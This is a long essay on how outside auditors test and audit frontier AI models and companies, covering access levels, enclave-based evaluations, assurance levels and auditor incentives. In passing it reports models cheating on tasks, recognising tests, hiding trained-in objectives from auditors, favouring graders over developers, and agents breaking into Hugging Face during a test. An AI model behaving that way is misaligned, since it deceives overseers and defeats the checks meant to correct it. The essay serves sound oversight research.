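Outputs are enough to measure anything a model does fairly often. Suppose a bank's model approves 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. An auditor who sends it *n* test applications from each group can measure the gap with a 95% margin of error of

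1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. With 100 applications per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.21/100 + 0.16/100), or about 12 percentage points. An auditor who measured a gap of 10 points could then say only that the true gap was probably between −2 and 22, which doesn't even establish which group the model favours. With 2,500 applications per group the margin falls to about 2.4 points, and the gap is unmistakable. The auditor needs 25 times as many queries to make the margin five times smaller, but doesn't need to see inside the model.

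Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something in a fraction *q* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

An auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A 95% chance would require about 300,000. A product that handles a million conversations a day would show the behaviour to about ten people daily. If the auditor doesn't see the behaviour in 10,000 conversations, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

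These calculations assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. An auditor can instead write prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, which makes an example easier to find but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even tests that closely imitate real use have trouble with sufficiently rare behaviour.

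In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict unwanted behaviour that testers haven't yet seen. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour. The highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The method is useful to an auditor with a limited budget, provided that the test queries come from the same mix as those in deployment.

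Black-box access can also give an auditor much more than a customer gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes under this term using a model before release, with its safety filters off, or in a version not trained to refuse requests. An auditor can then tell whether a model is unable to help make a weapon or merely refuses to. Some auditors may also read the model's written reasoning.

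Reviewing what a model did during a test can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a METR test in which GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found clear signs of such recognition in 52% of GPT-5.5's samples in one experiment.

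### Output probabilities

A language model usually picks each word at random, with some words more probable than others, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that an auditor who sees the probabilities can remove this source of chance from some tests. Suppose a model gives the correct letter in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.7. If the auditor sees only one answer, the score is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the auditor uses the probability as the score, it is 0.7 every time and the variance is zero.

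For a yes-or-no question, the auditor could also read a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer from the model's probabilities, without asking the question hundreds of thousands of times. But they would still have to think of the right question. The method works only when the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first can reach the same answer through a huge number of different chains of reasoning, and no single probability covers them all. Since many leading models now reason before they answer, probabilities are less useful for testing them than they used to be.

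Companies have a reason to withhold these numbers. Charnock and colleagues point out that people can use them to work out details of a model's size and internal design.

### Internal activity and weights

Casper and colleagues argue that a limited number of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't prove its absence without further assumptions. They see three main benefits in white-box access.

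An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. This is usually far more efficient than guessing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on models with public weights and then trying them on the closed models.

The auditor can also retrain the model. Safety training often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, and retraining on a small number of new examples can bring it back. Retraining shows the auditor what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a customer could do if the company lets customers retrain its models.

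Finally, the auditor can study the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With outputs alone, the auditor could only collect examples and look for differences. If nobody could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that it treats both alike. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for studying internal activity are imperfect.

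Marks and colleagues tested the value of access with a game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high ratings in ways its makers wouldn't want and to hide that it was doing so, then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that the team that failed could only send queries to the model, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

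This only weakly supports Casper and colleagues. With four teams, one failure could be due to skill or luck. The winning team that Goyal and colleagues describe had both the weights and the training data, so its success doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and found less benefit from looking inside the model. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and between 52% and 58% with the three best tools, all of which worked from the models' outputs. These tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts, which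 asked the target to continue a piece of text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply the investigator had begun.

The second of these tools exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up the clue. None of the tools that examined internal activity helped expose this behaviour. They helped with some of the models that were easier to audit, but on average they did worse than ordinary chat with the models trained most effectively not to confess.

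The comparison is limited because the investigator often used its tools badly, and a more capable one might get more out of internal data. The best output tools also required controls that a chat window doesn't offer, such as the ability to write the first words of the model's reply. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that white-box access would quickly reveal what a model is hiding. On the hardest type of model, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

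### Training data, logs and staff

A model's weights don't show why its developer trained it in a particular way, or who knew about a fault. To find out, auditors need access to the company's records and employees.

Training data can reveal the source of a problem. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor can also check whether the training data contains the test questions. Records of the training method can suggest what to test. If an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers, for example, an auditor would know to look for that group's biases.

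An auditor who can see a company's own test results can check its public claims and concentrate on what the company hasn't tested. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR only a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust the statement. Full reports and transcripts would have let it judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

Records from the middle of training may be especially valuable. MINT Research, which summarizes work on AI governance, describes a July 2026 proposal by Apollo for outsiders to assess whole training runs. Apollo argues that a tendency to deceive could appear partway through training and then become invisible before the final model, the version outsiders usually test. It suggests three levels of access: checkpoints, training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs.

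Apollo has already tried the first of these on a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario, a late checkpoint followed its grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Testing only the late checkpoint would not have revealed this increase.

Apollo's reason for examining the developer's responses is that a series of sensible corrections can add up to a bad result. If a company repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning in a model by training it on more acceptable examples, the company may teach the model to write pleasant reasoning without changing its conduct. No single decision would look wrong, so an auditor would have to see the whole sequence.

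After an accident, an investigator can learn what happened from logs, but may have to ask staff why they acted as they did, for example, why OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which resource matters most

Casper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that close scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access. They were partly responding to the industry. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated.

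*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer of the company's secrets. The paper leaves open the question of when an auditor needs more access.

Cen later took up that question with Goyal and Ho in "Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?" (November 2026). They replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out an audit. They then varied how far the probe could see into the model, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times. The size of the probe stood for the auditor's computing power. They tried this on three tasks:

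| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer reports a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
| Detect when a language model lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Access to one internal layer |

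In the fairness task, extra queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. Extra access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This fits the margin-of-error formula, which depends on the number of queries but not on the model's internal workings.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a substitute that reversed the model's decision but looked about equally confident. They scored the probe by the chance that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the probe's score, the internal layer nearest the output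 added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

On the same scale, access to one internal layer raised the score for detecting lies by an average of 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 examples but no internal access scored 0.90, while a probe with access to one layer and only 100 examples scored 0.92. With one layer and 3,000 examples, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

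These scores make lie detection look easier than it is. The probes had trained on cases in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when a model deliberately chose a different answer after a user had stated a harmful intention. More training examples often worsened the results on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes had become too specialised.

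The classifiers in the first two tasks each took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 adjustable values, while a modern language model has trillions. The third task used real language models, but the probes learned from correctly labeled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown deception wouldn't have. The study also didn't test the value of training data, logs or interviews. Its exact numbers are therefore little help in deciding how to audit GPT-6 Astra, but it is convincing in its main conclusion that the resource an auditor needs most depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

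Auditors and companies can therefore negotiate over access. A company that refuses to show its model's internal activity could offer more queries instead. That might be a good trade for a fairness audit, but it would be a bad one if the auditor suspected the company of manipulating the answers, because extra queries were useless for detecting manipulation without deeper access.

Computing power can matter more in a test of a real model than it did for these probes. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%. An auditor limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger, and performance was still rising at the larger one.

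Auditors also need time. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

### Protecting secrets during a test

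Deeper access creates a risk that an auditor will leak a company's weights or methods. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce it. A company can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface on its own servers, so the weights never leave. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. A company can also give auditors a mock model to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real one.

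Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts can forbid auditors from disclosing what they learn, and laws can forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors in the United States. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be less of a risk than a company's own employees, whom rival companies regularly try to recruit.

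Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions sent to a company's servers may end up in its next model's training data. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but companies usually won't give them the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

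They describe a way out that uses a secure enclave, a protected environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory with keys that the computer's owner can't read. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, so people elsewhere can check that it is the software they agreed to. A test works as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check the fingerprint.
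2. The company sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator sends in encrypted questions.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of it, but the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. When both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have agreed should receive them.

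In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

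The pilot still required some trust in Google. Rewriting the model to use only publicly available components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not fully check. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would want somebody else to do both. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

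The model was also fairly small and ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many. The encryption should slow a test by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, which should take less time once companies and evaluators have standard procedures.

The pilot was a black-box audit because AVERI saw only the model's outputs, though the questions were unusually well protected. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. So the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini performed.

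Similar hardware could help after an audit. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using it to let people verify that they are interacting with a compliant model. That would make it harder for a company to show one model to auditors and another to customers. But enclaves protect only data and software. When auditors interview staff or read internal messages, companies still have to rely on contracts and the auditors' discretion.

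## How an independent audit would work and who would pay for it

AVERI ran its questions on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a secure enclave. An audit would also examine how Google decides that a model is safe to release and whether Google's other models would have done worse. AVERI's main purpose is to work out how to do such audits. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI on 15 January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal".

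### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test measures what a model does under particular conditions. In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outside experts use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, such as how much computing power it used, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

An accurate test can still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

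- The company has many models, and the auditor tested one of the better-behaved ones.
- The company changed the system prompt, filters or tools after the test, so people are using a different product.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat runs as an agent with many tools.
- The company protects its public product well but protects the servers that hold its weights badly.

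The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first problem. Even an excellent test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed most of the danger, because it came from an internal research model.

An auditor of the whole company would therefore also look at its computing hardware and its decision-making. Hardware matters because the company may have used computing power it can't account for on a training run or internal deployment that it hasn't mentioned.

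### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with a contract that sets out its scope and the auditor's duties. The auditor then lists the claims to verify and the standards to apply, which come from the company's own safety framework, the law and industry best practice. The company's framework is a poor standard by itself. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and that existing laws generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about what the policies must achieve. An auditor who checked only for compliance could truthfully report that a company had followed a weak policy.

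Before running tests, the auditor should write down the questions, the measurements and what would count as success, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The auditor chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven agreed questions.

The evidence includes the auditor's own tests, the company's test results, incident reports, records of decisions and interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks the interviews matter most. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff can explain which documents matter and how people really make decisions. If a company refuses access without a good reason,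 Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company.

The auditor's own tests may also miss how a model behaves with ordinary users. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company's employee. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing indicates to it that anyone is checking. According to Krywko, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor would probably need both samples of real use and tests designed to provoke problems.

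The auditor reaches a conclusion on each claim and records the reasoning in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections go into the record. An arbitrator settles disputes the two sides can't resolve.

The final report states the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the recommendations. The company's board and senior executives receive the full report, and in some cases regulators do too. The public gets a summary or a redacted version, and the auditor states whether that version fairly represents the full report.

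Brundage and colleagues propose repeating different parts of the audit at different intervals. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as management and security, once or twice a year, and would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occurred. Automated tools would monitor the product continuously. The auditor's approval would lapse if the company changed something the approval depended on, for example by removing a filter. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit.

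### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of audit AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions. A higher level doesn't mean a company is safer, since an auditor could establish with high confidence that its safeguards are poor. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Recommended use |
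|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some documents and key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Minimum for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
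| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all relevant staff, and any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Research and pilots for now |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced visits, in addition to the above | Several million dollars a year | Research for now, perhaps later to verify treaties |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests detect and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it can't show whether staff do what the documents describe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level, though they admit that some other professions wouldn't call such limited work an audit.

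An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, compares its release checklists with what staff say, and checks that the model being examined is the one people are using. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the samples are representative. Suppose a company released 200 model versions for internal use in a year, and five of them skipped the required tests. An auditor who checked 20 at random would have only a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five.

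At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs and major decisions as they happen and account for the company's use of computing power. Several audit organisations take part, and someone other than the company has to pay them. They should be able to detect most concealment, but a company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring.

AAL-4 auditors assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check one another's work, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control and think it might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new way to cheat.

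In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer states, "We tested this model before using it internally." An auditor could check the claim as follows:

| Level | What the auditor would do | What the auditor could conclude |
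|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the test results, test the model and ask key staff when they began using it | The results look credible, but the dates depend on the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Repeat some tests, compare dates in logs and decision records, and interview the model's users | The company tested this model first, unless someone falsified the records or used it in a place the auditor didn't sample |
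| AAL-3 | Monitor training and internal deployment continuously | Staff made no significant use of the model before the tests, unless the company compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Check tamper-evident records and hardware, with several teams and unannounced visits | The claim is true even if the company tried to deceive the auditors |

AAL-2 looks like the lowest useful level for this claim, because the claim is about the order of events, which an AAL-1 auditor can't establish independently.

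The claim could also be true but not very reassuring, because "tested" might mean an afternoon of questions or three months of work. Testing can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The auditor would have to judge whether the tests were thorough and whether the company had run them safely.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a different plan, which they first published in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. If they leave the rules to industry, private companies end up making decisions about values that elected governments should make, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Hadfield and Clark would therefore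 divide the work:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve these outcomes.
3. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the private regulators to check that they achieve the outcomes.

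The private regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to lead the regulators to invent better methods, such as software that automatically samples a bank's transactions. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries and adapt its service to each country's goals.

Fathom, the non-profit whose survey found wide support for checks on children's AI products, proposes a voluntary version. Under this design, verifiers would certify the developers that chose to join, and those developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast with Hadfield and Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, describes the design as the basis of a California bill, SB 813. Fathom hopes the design will start a "race to the top" in safety standards.

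Legal protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also weakens their incentive to prevent accidents. If certification cut the share of any damage that a company expected to pay from 30% to 10%, the company would spend at most $10 million, down from $30 million, on a precaution that prevented an average of $100 million in damage. The verifier would then have to require precautions that the company would otherwise have taken voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

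Both designs also depend on the government's ability to measure outcomes. It can count fraudulent transactions every month, but disasters are too rare to judge a verifier by. Suppose each client of a careful verifier has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and each client of a careless one has a 10% chance. If each verifier has four clients with independent risks, the careful one will have a year without accidents 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and the careless one 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A government that waited for accidents would usually learn little in the first year. It would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, which requires some of the expertise that these designs were supposed to make unnecessary.

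### What happened to credit ratings

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks that competition among verifiers would make them lenient. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient agency. The ratings stopped matching the risks. The government certified the agencies, as it would Fathom's verifiers, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

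Scholl expects AI verifiers to enforce the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. He adds that a Fathom verifier could penalise a client only by withdrawing certification, which would end its income from that client. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose smaller penalties, but they too would risk losing the client.

Companies sometimes pay for honest checks of their own products. Brundage and colleagues mention Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer goods for manufacturers that volunteer for testing and pay for it. This can work if shoppers avoid goods without a trusted mark. Scholl's partial answer to such cases is that buyers of buildings want strict fire standards because their own buildings could burn down, while some buyers of AI might see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

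So customers will probably keep audits strict on faults that could hurt them, such as leaked data, but not on harm to other people. Audits that companies arrange and pay for themselves are therefore likely to be weakest on the dangers that most justify auditing frontier developers.

### Possible remedies and the evidence from finance

Large penalties could make leniency unprofitable. If an auditor gains *G* by keeping a client happy, has a probability *p* of being caught, and would then lose *F*, leniency pays whenever

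G > pF.

FTX's accountants paid a fine of just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, according to Scholl. If auditors expected a 10% chance of such a fine, it would cost them $74,500 on average. An AI auditor with a 25% profit margin could earn that much from one $300,000 audit. Losing their reputation can cost auditors far more. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's accounting scandal. But Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because so few remain.

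Making auditors liable for harm they fail to prevent would raise *F*. But AI auditors have little money compared with the damage a frontier model might cause, so they might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where audits are most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as the developer or the auditor remains liable for any harm.

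A government could also assign auditors at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Scholl says people discussed this for credit ratings, but he thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve. But auditors could still compete on accuracy if the government gave more work to those whose findings held up when a second team repeated the audit. Random assignment would be harder in practice, because few organisations can do this work and a draw might send experts on deception to investigate biological weapons.

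Pooled funding would stop auditors from depending on their clients for money. Every developer would pay into a fund, and a regulator or an independent body would pay the auditors. Ten $1 million audits a year would cost 0.02% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. But auditors would still need the companies' goodwill to get access, so pooled funding would work better if auditors also had a legal right of access.

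Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. They are more likely to help with ordinary accidents at businesses that use AI than with the unfamiliar dangers of developing frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues consider much harder to insure.

In other fields, auditors often try to keep each client's fees below 10% or 15% of their annual total. That is hard with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15%, and more than ten to stay below 10%. It would have to audit most of the frontier industry, which would leave few clients for other auditors. Firms could avoid this by also auditing smaller AI companies or doing other kinds of work, as long as they didn't sell advice to the developers they audited.

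The Enron scandal shows why it is a problem for auditors to sell advice to the companies they audit. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so the firm had large consulting fees to protect and sometimes audited work it had helped to design. The United States responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which reduced such conflicts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could set standards, repeat audits to check their quality and withdraw auditors' credentials.

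The evidence that such reforms work is mixed. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking in audits. They needed the power to inspect to find these faults, but the faults have continued under inspection, and companies still pay their own auditors. Smaller changes have some support. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them, and other work suggesting that publishing the terms of an audit may help. They found little evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors, so they recommend more research rather than a particular alternative.

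Even honest financial auditors have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud. The public tends to think a clean audit means no fraud occurred, but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. A clean AAL-1 or AAL-2 report on an AI company would invite the same misunderstanding, so the public summary should state the audit's level and the limits of that level.

### Whether there are enough auditors

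Brundage and colleagues estimate that, at the start of 2026, probably only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on independent safety tests of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff. The British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

METR is small but no longer short of money. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

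Hiring is harder. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which cites Business Insider. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said the problem was finding talented people, since METR recruits from the same small group as the developers. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing ten developers once a year would occupy 50 people full time, more than METR's whole staff. The whole field could supply that many, but only by giving up much of its other work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, which is a more demanding standard.

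Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Auditors also need to keep secrets safe. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an auditor with access to several developers' secrets would be a much more attractive target.

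Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because there are so few experts. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. AVERI has a looser rule, and its initial $7.5 million came partly from AI company employees, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried", according to The Decoder. Such donors may want their employers held to account, but many AI company employees also own shares in the companies they work for.

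Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that some METR staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risks. These connections could affect which dangers METR looks for, though they don't show that its findings are biased. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would still let people who had recently left a developer do narrow technical work under someone else's direction.

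The field also lacks agreed standards. In December 2025, METR, AVERI and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, covers evaluators' independence, access and disclosure. For example, an evaluator's pay can't depend on the results. AEF-1 doesn't specify how safe a developer has to be, and in September 2026 Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Two competent auditors could therefore agree on all the facts about a company but disagree about whether it had passed.

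## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, before the field had agreed on what a rigorous audit involves, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with embedded evaluators. These evaluators work for outside organisations but can use some of a company's internal systems, read some of its records and question some of its staff. An evaluator who stays for months can follow a training run as it happens and notice when staff ignore a warning. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, had six days to reconstruct what had already happened. The two companies offered very different terms, and both argued with the evaluators about what they could publish.

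### The pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We must pace the frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises its plan for slowing AI development:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
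2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The second and third steps depend on the first. A company that agreed to slow down would want to know that its competitors had slowed down too, and evaluators inside each company could check.

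Amodei said the matter had become urgent because models were increasingly able to build their successors and because there had been a string of safety incidents in the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The outside evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

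Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise the same day, according to thezvi. He said evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that frontier developers agreed to set up:

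1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
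4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

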